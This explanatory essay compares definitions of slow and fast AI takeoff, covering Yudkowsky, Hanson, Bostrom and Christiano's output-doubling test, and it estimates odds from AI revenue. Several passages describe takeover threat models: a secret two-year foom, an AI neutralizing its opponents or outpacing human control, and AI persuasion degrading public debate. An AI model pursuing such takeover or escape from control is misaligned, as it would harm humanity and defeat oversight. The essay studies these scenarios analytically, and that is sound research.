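# Slow and fast AI takeoff, and how to measure the difference

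## What takeoff means, and what "slow" and "fast" can refer to

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, along with the accompanying changes in the world. Most writing about takeoff sorts predictions into "slow" and "fast", but authors use these words to describe different things. Some use them for how long the period lasts, some for whether progress comes in a jump, and some for whether a single project gets far ahead of all the others.

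The word "takeoff" has a narrow and a wide use. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on a forum that has hosted much of this debate, describes the process by which an AI goes from some threshold, often human level, to being superintelligent and capable enough to control the fate of civilization. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), a catalogue of different authors' definitions, applies the word to everything that happens in the world as powerful AI develops. This wide use also covers economies and governments, which may change later or more slowly than the AI does.

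Takeoff speed is separate from timelines. A timeline is how long it takes from now until AI reaches a given level, and takeoff speed is how fast AI improves after that. Suppose one forecaster expects human-level AI in 2030 and vastly more capable AI in 2050, while another expects them in 2060 and 2061. The first forecaster has the shorter timeline but expects a slower takeoff, lasting twenty years rather than one.

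The usual starting point for takeoff is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. The usual end point is superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. According to Barnett, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets a higher threshold in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where takeoff ends only when a system vastly exceeds the combined intellect of present-day humanity. An AI could outperform every expert in their own field and still fall short of eight billion people working together, so the same events would count as a longer takeoff under Bostrom's definition.

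### Growth that feeds on itself

Most arguments for a rapid takeoff rest on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the methods by which it thinks, and then uses the improved methods to make further improvements. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains the idea with bonds in *Hard Takeoff* (2008). An investor who holds 1,000 dollars in bonds at 5 percent and spends the interest receives 50 dollars every year. The total received grows along a straight line, y = m·t, where t is time and m is a constant rate. An investor who buys more bonds with the interest has a holding whose growth depends on its own size:

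dy/dt = m·y, which gives y = e^(m·t) for a holding that starts at 1.

This is exponential growth, meaning that the doubling time is constant. At 5 percent, the holding doubles about every fourteen years, whether it grows from 1,000 dollars to 2,000 or from a million to two million.

Superexponential growth is faster still, because the doubling time keeps shrinking. If the first doubling takes eight years, the next four, the next two and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into sixteen years. Yudkowsky mentions an equation of this kind, dy/dt = e^y. Starting from zero, its solution is y = −ln(1 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1. He does not claim that AI would literally do this, and any real process would meet physical limits. But Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is an exponential produced by human engineers, whose brains stay the same.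 He finds it hard to believe that the curve would keep the same shape once the improving computers did the research themselves.

Recursive self-improvement can be fast or slow. Yudkowsky describes an AI that is still improving itself but needs another fifty years to make just the changes it has planned, and he counts it as having flatlined. He thinks such loops mostly either stall or explode, because steady, moderate growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. A commenter under the post objected that m in the bond equation can take any value, so the equation doesn't separate fast from slow and is of little use without an estimate of m. The commenter is right about the equation, but Yudkowsky's claim is about long chains of such loops, each acting on the next, and he concedes that he can't predict their course quantitatively.

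Self-improvement also comes in degrees. Barnett reports the view of Eric Drexler, a technology researcher, that the world already improves itself recursively, because people use technology to improve technology. Drexler's scale runs from the entire world working to improve a system to a single system improving only itself, with almost no outside help. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from an argument about where AI research would fall on that scale.

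### The 2008 debate and Bostrom's three durations

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued for several weeks in blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects them. "Foom" is a sound effect that stands for an AI very quickly improving its own capabilities, and "hard takeoff" means much the same. Yudkowsky credited the underlying idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned that a machine smarter than its makers would also design machines better than they could. It could therefore build a smarter machine, which could build one smarter still. Good called this an intelligence explosion.

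Hanson opened with a parable about a company, UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until it can emerge and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case Hanson could find was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. In 1968 the team showed the public the first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, having displaced almost nobody. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these accumulate across a large community of makers and users.

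Yudkowsky found the comparison baffling because Engelbart's team improved its tools but not the human brains that did the inventing, whereas an AI that rewrites itself changes the inventor. He thought the dawn of life was the only event of comparable size, since it began when a single self-copying molecule started a process that nothing else on Earth was doing yet.

On 18 November 2008 Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would change, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent. He took Yudkowsky to put it at more than 10 percent. This scenario combines a sudden jump with a single winner, and the last posts of the debate show that Yudkowsky's thesis depended on the growth happening in one place more than on its speed. On 10 December Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's scenario as one AI growing from unimportant to strong enough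 to take over the world within roughly a week. Yudkowsky replied the next day that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. Hanson pointed out that if people could see the AI after one year, they would have another year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that they were still talking about a *local* foom, and that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard-of.

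Hanson also predicted rapid change. He saw history as a series of growth modes (animal brains, humans, farming and industry), each much faster than the last. From the earlier transitions he estimated that the next one would take a few years at most, and that the world economy would then double every week to every month, compared with about every twenty-five years at present. In 2011 he and Yudkowsky held a live debate on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first movers of the farming and industrial revolutions did. Yudkowsky suggested shorter labels for the two sides, "highly centralized" and "highly decentralized", neither of which refers to speed.

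Bostrom's book of 2014 shifted attention to the clock. Chapter 4, as the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* describes it, deals with how fast a human-level AI might become superintelligent. Bostrom's classes, which Barnett sets out, run from the moment a system is roughly human-level to the moment it exceeds humanity combined:

- a fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days;
- a moderate takeoff takes months or years;
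- a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries.

Bostrom expected a slow takeoff to give governments and other institutions time to react, and to let people test each technology before a more powerful one arrived. In a fast takeoff, people would have only hours or days to respond, so events inside one project would matter far more, which brings Bostrom's fast class close to the 2008 scenario. The two match only approximately, because the two-year foom that Yudkowsky was willing to accept is a hard takeoff in his terms but a moderate one in Bostrom's.

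Barnett also notes that some people object to measuring takeoff in clock time. They would rather measure it by how much alignment work (work on making AI do what its designers intend) can be done in that time. Two years with thousands of researchers might allow more of this work than ten years with a handful. This measure would track what many people worry about, but nobody has a good way to calculate it.

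### Duration, continuity and concentration

The 2008 dispute and Bostrom's classes concern different properties of a takeoff. *Duration* is the time between a stated starting level and a stated final level. *Continuity* is whether progress between those levels keeps to its earlier trend or jumps above it. *Concentration* is how much of the gains go to one project, company or country.

A takeoff's duration, continuity and concentration have separate practical consequences. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains why the pace matters by contrasting two scenarios. In a slow takeoff, people can see the change coming and have time to test AI systems slightly below human level and involve governments, though no single actor controls the result. In a fast takeoff, there is little warning, the safety work has to be ready beforehand without trial and error, and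 whoever has the first such AI controls the process. The features of each scenario need not occur together, because time to pass a law depends on duration, warning depends largely on continuity, and control by one actor depends on concentration. For example, a takeoff could last five years, long enough for several rounds of legislation, while one company held every important system throughout.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason for concern that depends only on how long takeoff lasts. An intelligence explosion would force societies to handle questions such as the rights of digital beings far faster than their institutions can work, with no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. A fast enough change would cause this problem even if everyone had predicted its timing to the month.

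Continuity needs a measure, and the usual one comes from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the history of technology for what it suggests about AI. In the definition that Barnett quotes, a discontinuity occurs when an advance pushes some measure of progress well above what extrapolating the past would have predicted. Its size is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. Take a test score that has risen by 2 points a year. One day a new system adds 20 points at once:

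20 points ÷ 2 points per year = 10 years.

If a score that had been rising by 2 points a year suddenly gains 20, it has jumped ten years. If the 20 points had arrived over a year, 2 of them would belong to the old trend and the jump would be nine years. If the score had already been rising by 20 points a year, the same sudden gain would be a one-year jump. The measure captures how surprising a gain is relative to the earlier pace, but not how large it is or how much it matters.

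It also depends on which past trend the analyst chooses, which Grace's definition explicitly leaves to judgment. For land speed records, AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years when it fitted one straight line through all the records, but found jumps of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years when it treated the same records as several straight trends. A given gain in speed equals more years of progress when the trend before it is flatter.

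Barnett turned Grace's definition around. A "continuous takeoff", in his sense, is one in which the development of powerful AI roughly follows the path that extrapolation from past progress would have predicted. Some readers objected to the word and preferred "gradual" or "incremental", and they had mathematics on their side. In mathematics a curve is continuous if it has no breaks, so that it passes through every value on its way up. That excludes very little. Consider a score that follows an S-shaped curve,

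f(t) = 100 / (1 + e^(−k·t)),

where t is in years and k sets the steepness. The curve is continuous for every value of k. The climb from 10 points to 90 takes about 4.4/k years. With k = 1 that is four years and five months; with k = 1,000 it is about a day and a half. Both curves meet the mathematical condition, yet nobody who had watched the steep one in the preceding months would have expected what came next, and nobody would call it gradual. Strict continuity does not suit real records anyway. They move in steps, one for each new system, even when every step is small. "Gradual" is the better word for progress that stays near its earlier trend, provided that one remembers how steep a trend can be.

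Concentration has no agreed unit, but in 2008 Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. The gap widens when competitors start with unequal resources, when past wins make the next win easier, and when quality depends on a few crucial design choices instead of many small ones. It narrows when competitors can learn what others are doing, share standards, and need supplies from one another. Farming and industry produced less lopsided winners than the origin of life did, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking much more easily. None of his factors is a speed, but Yudkowsky proposed adding how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. That would link concentration to pace, and much of their disagreement is about how strong the link is.

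### Cases that pull the properties apart

Hanson expected whole brain emulation, the copying of human brains into software, to bring about an economy that doubles in weeks or months and has no dominant project. This is among the fastest futures anyone has described in detail, but it is the opposite of foom in concentration. Whether it counts as continuous depends on how far back one looks. It would be an enormous departure from two centuries of industrial growth, but it would also be the next in a longer series of growth modes, and Hanson considers it precedented. Barnett's definition has the same difficulty, since anyone who extrapolated from progress between 1700 and 1800 would have badly underestimated progress between 1800 and 1900.

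Progress can be both smooth and steep. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, while observers can measure it only vaguely. When it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a third-tier journal. When it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, although the growth rate is the same. Starting from 0.1, the AI reaches about 24 after five years, 73 after six and 219 after seven. An analyst who knew the right measure and had spotted the tripling would find no discontinuity. One who expected the sixth year's gain of 49 points to repeat would see a gain of 146 instead. This takeoff is short in duration but gradual in path. Its concentration is unspecified, since one company or fifty could own the AI.

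In another case, AI stays well below human level for decades, then somebody finds a missing idea and within a week has a system that outdoes everyone. The timeline is long, the duration very short, and the discontinuity large on almost any measure. This does not determine concentration, because the finder may keep the idea secret and pull ahead alone, or may have published it before anyone understood its value.

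A long timeline can end in a short takeoff even if progress stays on trend throughout. A commenter on the LessWrong post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* supposes that simply training larger systems leads all the way to superintelligence, but that this takes 10^34 arithmetic operations, which puts it far off. The first AI able to transform the economy might need 3 × 10^33, about a third as many. If the computation that developers can afford triples in a year, the two arrive about a year apart.

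In the 2008 scenario of a two-year secret foom, whether progress looks continuous can depend on the observer. Engineers inside the project might see steady gains every week, while the rest of the world would see nothing for two years and then a machine beyond its control. Another commenter under the same post similarly argues that self-improvement is incremental from the AI's perspective, even when hardly anything outside the AI contributes to it. That commenter would rather ask whether progress happens inside one system or in the wider economy.

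| Case | Duration | Continuity | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's economy of weekly or monthly doublings | A few years at most for the transition | A leap against industrial growth, in line with earlier growth modes | Low |
| An AI whose IQ triples yearly | About a year from below average to far above anyone | Gradual | Open |
| A long wait, then one missing idea | Days | Discontinuous | Open; high if the finder keeps the secret |
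| Training ever larger systems, 3 × 10^33 to 10^34 operations | About a year | Gradual | Open |
| A two-year foom in secret | Two years | Possibly gradual inside the project, sudden outside it | High |

Speed and continuity are separate properties, so rejecting a discontinuity is not by itself a reason to expect a slower takeoff. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* defends the decline in confidence that AI will arrive through a discontinuity, but holds that many of Yudkowsky's 2008 arguments remain sound because they support a fast, continuous takeoff as well as a discontinuous one.

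### How authors' definitions differ

Barnett compiled his catalogue because people would argue for a slow or a fast takeoff and then, when he asked what they meant, describe something quite different from what he had assumed. Its entries differ first in what they measure. Yudkowsky's foom concerns whether one system outstrips the world's ability to control it, and Bostrom's classes are based on clock time. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses world output, and calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year.

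Tobias Baumann would measure takeoff by how quickly autonomous AI systems come to account for a larger share of economic activity. This avoids thresholds such as "human level", which he distrusts because AI will probably surpass people in some fields long before others. He also allows for measuring takeoff in economic time, which adjusts for the rate of growth, or political time, which adjusts for the rate of social change. If world output doubles every twenty-five years today and came to double every year, each of those years would contain as much growth as twenty-five years do now, so a takeoff that took two calendar years would take fifty years in economic time.

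Other entries concern whether the future stays predictable. The "event horizon", an idea that goes back to the writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge, is a point after which present models of progress break down. This is nearly the opposite of Barnett's continuous takeoff. "Accelerating change", which Barnett associates mainly with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is the idea that AI capabilities follow smooth exponential curves, a narrower and bolder claim than continuity. Drexler expects many separate AI services rather than one central system. He thinks these services will exist before any general system, and that each will be better at its own task than a general system.

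Barnett also describes a "no takeoff" view, the belief that AI will never push economic growth to very high rates, perhaps above 30 percent in a year. He notes that growth has slowed since the 1960s despite personal computers and the internet. Someone with the "no takeoff" view can still expect superintelligent machines, and would then believe in a takeoff under the narrow definition, which concerns the machine.

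These definitions can classify the same history differently. Suppose AI reaches human level and two years later exceeds all of humanity combined, following a trend that forecasters had drawn years before. Five companies stay level with one another, and world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. This takeoff is moderate in Bostrom's classification, slow in Christiano's sense and continuous in Barnett's. It is not a foom, because no single company pulled ahead, and Hanson could fairly say he was right about that. A government official who had heard only that experts expected a "slow takeoff" would have planned for it to happen in a later decade.

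### "Smooth" and "sharp" instead

*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term* was written with someone like that official in mind. Its author had long assumed that "slow takeoff" meant one that takes more calendar time. The post traces the confusion to Christiano, who popularized the phrase and expected both a smoother path and later dates. It proposes "smooth" and "sharp", or the older "soft" and "hard", and leaves out "continuous" and "discontinuous" only because they have too many syllables for people to keep using them.

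The change matters because a "slow" takeoff may bring large effects *sooner* than a "fast" one. If two worlds reach superintelligence in the same year, the sharp world has only weak AI until shortly before then, while the smooth world must already have moderately powerful AI five years earlier and fairly powerful AI two years earlier. The smooth world therefore has stronger AI at every date before the end, and feels its effects first. The two worlds probably won't reach superintelligence at the same time, though. In the smooth world, AI helps with AI research all along, and better AI speeds up the next round. In the sharp world, nobody applies AI seriously to its own development until late. The post therefore predicts, with low confidence, that the smooth path is quicker on average. This depends on how much earlier AI speeds up research, which the post doesn't measure. Even if the prediction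 is wrong, "slow" still suggests spare time that a smooth takeoff does not guarantee.

Commenters agreed with the complaint more than with the proposed new terms. One thought that "smooth" sounds as reassuring as "slow" because it suggests that ordinary people would have time to adjust, though the same events might seem abrupt to them. Another preferred "concentrated" and "distributed" because they cared most about whether power ends up in one place or many. A third pointed out that the new terms leave out duration, since simply scaling systems up could give a smooth takeoff in which almost no time passes between the first transformative AI and a generally superhuman one.

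One commenter gave the most radical reply, that any pair of opposites is too coarse. The commenter wrote that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another, and that nobody agrees on where a takeoff begins or ends. The commenter usually names a starting point and an end point, then says how long the period between them might last. One such period runs from when AI first alarms senior people in government to when a set of AI systems could take over the world if they wanted to. Both points are vague, as the commenter admits, and the first depends on who is in office. But if two people give different numbers for that period, they at least know that they disagree.

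## Christiano's test: does world output double in four years before it doubles in one?

In 2018 Paul Christiano defined slow takeoff in a way that can be checked against economic statistics. He predicted that world output will double over some full four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If the one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast by his definition. World output means the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. The version that AI Impacts reproduces adds that an eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year doubling.

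The four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise, in a growing economy, every four-year interval that included a one-year doubling would also count as a doubling. For example, if output doubled during 2040, it would also have at least doubled between the start of 2037 and the end of 2040.

Output that grows at a constant yearly rate g doubles after n years, where (1 + g)^n = 2. At 3 percent a year, n = ln 2 / ln 1.03, or about 23 years. Solving for g instead gives the growth that each doubling time requires:

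| Time to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23.4 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The United States came close to the growth rate that doubles output in four years when it mobilized for the Second World War. Its real output nearly doubled in six years, and growth exceeded 17 percent for three years in a row. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be faster than that, and it would cover the whole world.

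Growth doesn't have to be constant for a takeoff to count as slow. Suppose world output grows by 10, 15, 22 and 30 percent in successive years and then doubles in the fifth. The first four years multiply output by 1.10 × 1.15 × 1.22 × 1.30 ≈ 2.01, so this takeoff is slow in Christiano's sense. If output instead grows by 3, 4, 8 and 20 percent in the first four years, it rises by only 39 percent before the doubling year, and the takeoff is fast, even though growth sped up every year.

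### What the test is for

Christiano expects weaker AI systems to have transformed the world before the first extremely powerful AI arrives. He thinks AI that can push growth to something like 50 percent a year will come before AI that can double output in a year, probably by a matter of years. Governments and safety researchers would then be working amid obvious upheaval. The view he opposes is that life goes on much as usual until one group is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on all the others combined. Growth would jump from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent, with no period of around 30 percent in between.

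Christiano also expects explosive growth in the long run. He bases this on the history of world output's doubling time, which he lists in *Hyperbolic growth*. The doubling that ended around the year 1000 took about 1,000 years. Later ones took 600 years (ending in 1570), 200 (1765), 100 (1860) and 40 (1900). The doubling time fell to 15 years by 1975, then rose to more than 20. The largest drop between consecutive entries in the list is threefold, from 600 years to 200. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense requires a larger drop, from more than four years to one year or less.

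A report by Tom Davidson for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, describes how the acceleration could resume. More ideas raise output, more output funds more AI systems, and more AI systems produce more ideas. Davidson finds that a wide range of growth models predict explosive growth, which he defines as more than 30 percent a year, if capital such as computers can replace labor very effectively. This argument is compatible with either result of Christiano's test, because the result depends on how much AI adds to the economy before explosive growth begins.

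Yudkowsky thought that even this framing misdescribed his view. In a long online exchange about the 2018 essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he wrote that he mainly expected growth to stay around 5 percent a year until an AI kills everyone and remakes the world, so no economist would be alive to record growth of 3,000 percent. If dismantling the solar system over a few days counts as a one-year doubling, he would predict that no four-year doubling would come before it.

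### Whether output lags behind the events that matter

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues that growth statistics track the wrong thing. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would cause both the point of no return and the growth in output, but he sees no reason to expect the same delay before each.

AI could easily take longer to raise world output than to shift political or military power. Speeding up the whole economy means designing and testing new products, building factories and displacing established firms. A political or military takeover may need much less. Kokotajlo imagines an AI that costs a million dollars a day to run. It would be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a single copy might become the power behind a political faction. Rival governments might also keep their best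 systems off the market, or AI persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that nobody could agree on a response. In any of these cases, world growth might barely change until it was too late.

He offers two scenarios in which output is a misleading measure. In the first, useful AI systems take years to spread through the economy, but everyone can see the research progress. People are alarmed, many companies have comparable systems, and smaller failures give warning of larger ones. Then self-improving AI arrives just before the earlier inventions reach the factories, and growth jumps from 3 percent to 300 percent without a period at 30 percent. This takeoff is fast in Christiano's sense, although it has most of what people hope for in a slow one. In the second, a government requisitions the country's main computing centers and builds a human-level AI that costs 10,000 dollars per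 hour of thought. The AI soon neutralizes its opponents, but it is so expensive that the economy takes four years to double. This takeoff is slow in Christiano's sense, but it comes without the warning that a slow takeoff was supposed to provide.

Kokotajlo also pointed to European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but he dates the real pickup in world growth to around 1850. One commenter replied that growth was already extraordinary by 1700. The population of the United Kingdom grew by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, enough to double it, and by 0.39 percent a year between 1500 and 1700. At the earlier rate, the world's population would have multiplied about 4,000 times between 5000 BC and 1000 AD, while by standard estimates it multiplied about 50 times. Kokotajlo agreed that growth in the most advanced countries is a better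 measure than world growth, and that the historical case supported him less than he had thought.

His two scenarios are harder to rebut. A four-year doubling gives people time to respond only if it happens before the point of no return, and Christiano's definition doesn't require that. A fast result is also compatible with years of public alarm. The test is still a clear forecast about the economy, but a weaker guide to how much warning people will have.

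### Bottlenecks

Yudkowsky had a different reason for expecting output to stay on trend. He thinks technology no longer limits most of the economy. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, but then spend years getting permission to sell it, so an AI that did the design work in an hour would change almost nothing. He also blames regulation for most of the cost of houses, aircraft and medical devices. If governments cared so much about doubling output, he said, they could open their borders and allow more building today. In his view, AI could therefore improve for years while output hardly moved, and the company that ends the world might still be waiting for approval to sell a true self-driving car when it does so.

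Christiano answered that better AI could help produce factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and everything else that goes into a data center. He expected some places to refuse to build them, but thought it improbable that every country would. Yudkowsky replied that the whole developed world rejects open borders and that regulators everywhere make the same mistakes. Christiano also denied that AI needs to reach every industry. By his estimate, Google was already 1 percent of the American economy, and in his scenario Google and its peers would grow to 10 or 20 percent.

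The physical economy also has delays. Another commenter on the growth debate asked whether a superintelligent model released tomorrow would let the world make four times as many cars, houses and aircraft within five years. Real estate and leasing make up almost 14 percent of American output, and they would not boom until household incomes had risen a lot. But slow construction and factory building would delay both doublings, and delaying the one-year doubling leaves more time for a four-year doubling to come first. Yudkowsky's version avoids this problem because he expects a sufficiently capable AI to bypass the bottlenecks all at once.

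The two tried to turn this into a bet. Christiano suggested that world output would grow by 10 percent in some year before any catastrophe, compared with 3 to 4 percent at the time. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic. He said that his model allowed for 10 percent growth, but that growth clearly caused by AI would fit Christiano's forecast much better than his own. Christiano could collect as soon as growth reached 10 percent, while Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended. They did not settle the terms that night.

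### Which prices to use

World output adds together haircuts, steel and software by weighting each by its price, and measured growth can depend greatly on which year's prices are used. *Some Unorthodox Ways To Achieve High GDP Growth* (johnswentworth, LessWrong, 2024) uses electronics as the example. A device that now fits in a pocket would have cost millions of dollars in 1984, so at 1984 prices output has since grown by several orders of magnitude, nearly all of it from electronics. At 2024 prices, the electronics made before about 2004 are worth almost nothing, and the industry contributed close to zero growth over the period.

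A reader of Christiano's essay raised a related problem. If a basket of goods costs 100 dollars and AI makes half of it ten times cheaper, the basket costs 55 dollars and the same money buys about 1.8 times as much. If AI makes that half 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs just over 50 dollars and the same money buys about twice as much. Measured output differs little between the two cases, although the second world would be far stranger.

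Statistical agencies reduce the problem by updating their price weights regularly. This works well when prices change gradually, but some prices would collapse during a one-year doubling, and economists using different weights could disagree about whether output had doubled. Christiano accepts this, and thinks it fairly likely that takeoff will be fast on some plausible measures of output and slow on others, depending largely on how one values AI research relative to other mental work. He considers a fast takeoff fairly unlikely on the valuation most favorable to him, which is the present value of everything on Earth as alien accountants would assess it.

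### A gradual takeoff that counts as fast

The test can also indicate a fast takeoff when AI improves steadily. The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this with a sketch in which AI's part of the economy grows faster than the rest and eventually overtakes it. While AI's part is small, even very rapid growth in it barely affects the total.

Christiano replied with a simple model. If AI can replace people perfectly, total output is human output plus AI output. In the table below, human output stays at 100 and AI output grows by a constant factor every year.

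| Year | Total if AI output triples yearly | Growth | Total if AI output quadruples yearly | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101.2 | | 100.2 | |
| 1 | 103.7 | 2% | 100.8 | 1% |
| 2 | 111.1 | 7% | 103.1 | 2% |
| 3 | 133.3 | 20% | 112.5 | 9% |
| 4 | 200 | 50% | 150 | 33% |
| 5 | 400 | 100% | 300 | 100% |

If AI output triples every year and human output stays constant, total output grows by 98 percent in the four years before it first doubles in one. If human output also grows by 3 percent a year, the four-year increase is about 122 percent, and the takeoff is slow in Christiano's sense. If AI output instead quadruples every year, the four-year increase is only 50 percent, or 68 percent with growth in human output, so the takeoff is fast even though AI output grows at a steady rate without any discontinuity. With 3 percent growth in human output, the takeoff is fast when AI output grows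 by a factor of more than about 3.2 a year.

The model leaves out complementarity, the extra output that people and AI produce by working together. A programmer with an AI assistant, for example, may write more than the two would separately. Christiano considers this effect massive today, and even a modest amount of it would raise output earlier and slow the takeoff considerably. A commenter disagreed and cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up only part of a process has limited benefit. If AI does half of a job instantly, the other half still takes just as long, so the worker is at most twice as productive. The large gains come when AI does the whole job and so no longer complements anyone.

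Christiano moved toward "fast" on his own test. When he wrote the 2018 essay, he gave a 30 percent chance that the one-year doubling would come first. In his comment on the post he raised this to 40 or 50 percent, but almost all of it was for worlds close to the dividing line, like the one where AI output quadruples. He put the chance of a sudden jump from insignificance to dominance, which his test also counts as fast, below 10 percent and falling.

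### AI revenue before explosive growth

In 2023 Christiano suggested using the yearly revenue of general AI systems before growth becomes explosive as a substitute that could provide evidence earlier. He wrote that on the slow view this revenue should reach tens of trillions of dollars, so that AI's eventual takeover of the economy looks like a natural extension of the trend. On the fast view it should be smaller. Since supporters of that view hadn't given a figure, he spread their prediction evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10 million, about what ten people in a basement might earn, to $10 trillion.

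An even spread on a logarithmic scale gives each tenfold increase the same probability. There are six tenfold increases between 10 million and 10 trillion, so each has a probability of one sixth. Suppose revenue reaches R dollars a year and no explosion has happened. The part of the range below R is then ruled out, and the probability that the fast view had given to the part above it is

(13 − log₁₀ R) / 6,

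since 10 trillion is 10^13. The slow view had predicted with near certainty that revenue would get this far. The odds therefore shift toward it by the inverse, 6 / (13 − log₁₀ R).

Christiano guessed that revenue would be around 1 billion dollars in 2023. Revenue at that level covers two of the six steps, which gives a factor of 6/4, or 1.5. At 100 billion dollars, it covers four steps, and the factor is 6/2, or 3. He expected revenue to reach 10 billion dollars within two or three years, if not sooner.

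Revenue grew much faster than that. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in 10 billion dollars and Anthropic about 17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Companies also quote annualized revenue, or run rate, which projects their current pace over a full year. Anthropic's run rate was about 81 billion dollars at the end of October, according to a regulatory filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about 50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

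The OpenAI figure is less certain. In late September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources who put it near 70 billion. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) attributes the later reduction to 50 billion partly to accounting. The lower figure fits the quarterly result better, since 10 billion a quarter is 40 billion a year. The two companies also count sales through cloud partners differently. Anthropic includes them in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, as the Russian-language report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains.

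Adding the two run rates anyway gives 131 billion dollars, which the formula converts to a factor of about 3.2. The uncertainty hardly matters because the scale is logarithmic, and using 70 billion for OpenAI would only raise the factor to 3.3. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Someone who held that estimate before AI earned anything would now put the chance at about 14 percent.

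| Yearly revenue | Share of the range used up | Shift toward slow | Chance of fast, starting from one in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 33% | 1.5 | 25% |
| $10 billion | 50% | 2 | 20% |
| $100 billion | 67% | 3 | 14% |
| $131 billion | 69% | 3.2 | 14% |
| $1 trillion | 83% | 6 | 8% |

The whole calculation depends on the spread that Christiano chose for his opponents. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a fast takeoff, rejected that spread in the same thread. He thinks that present language models are not an early form of AGI, so his belief about takeoff implies nothing about how much money they will make. He compared this belief to the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't predict the half-life of tritium and is no less sound for that. Byrnes would estimate AI revenue from what the products can do and how large their markets are. Translation alone was reportedly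 a 60-billion-dollar industry, and tourists were using crude machine translation in the 1990s, so he thought it had always been obvious that ordinary AI could earn a billion dollars.

Christiano replied that a claim about takeoff speed does imply a prediction. If systems short of AGI transform the world before AGI exists, then takeoff was slow, whatever those systems are called. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore expect such systems to level off before they transform the world. Byrnes suggested that they might become about as important as the internet or the printing press and then stop improving. Christiano asked where Byrnes would put the ceiling, and why a trillion dollars should be possible but ten trillion impossible. He also denied that progress so far had been obvious in advance, since few people had known that a system trained to imitate human text could handle customer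 support or help software engineers.

Byrnes is right that Christiano should not have assigned him a forecast, and the choice of forecast greatly affects the result. If a believer in fast takeoff had always taken the first 100 billion dollars for granted and spread the prediction evenly between 100 billion and 10 trillion, revenue of 131 billion would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.06. Christiano allowed for this when he said that a person's entire update might come between 1 trillion and 10 trillion. He also conceded that a fast takeoff in the strict sense remains possible until AI earns around 100 trillion a year. Extending the range that far lowers today's factor from 3.2 to 2.4. But his demand for a ceiling is fair, because someone who doesn't name one can explain any revenue after the fact.

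He knew that until the explosion itself, evidence of this kind can only count against the fast view. He compared two people, one who says the world will end on a fixed date and another who says it could end at any time before then. Every uneventful day makes the second person's view a little less likely. Revenue has another weakness as a measure, because it counts transactions between companies but not those within a company. If large firms use their best AI mainly for their own research, much of its value will never appear as sales. For this reason, Christiano thought spending on AI might be a more reliable measure. Anthropic's filing lists 900.9 billion dollars in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing. The company expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030.

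### Where the test stands at the end of 2026

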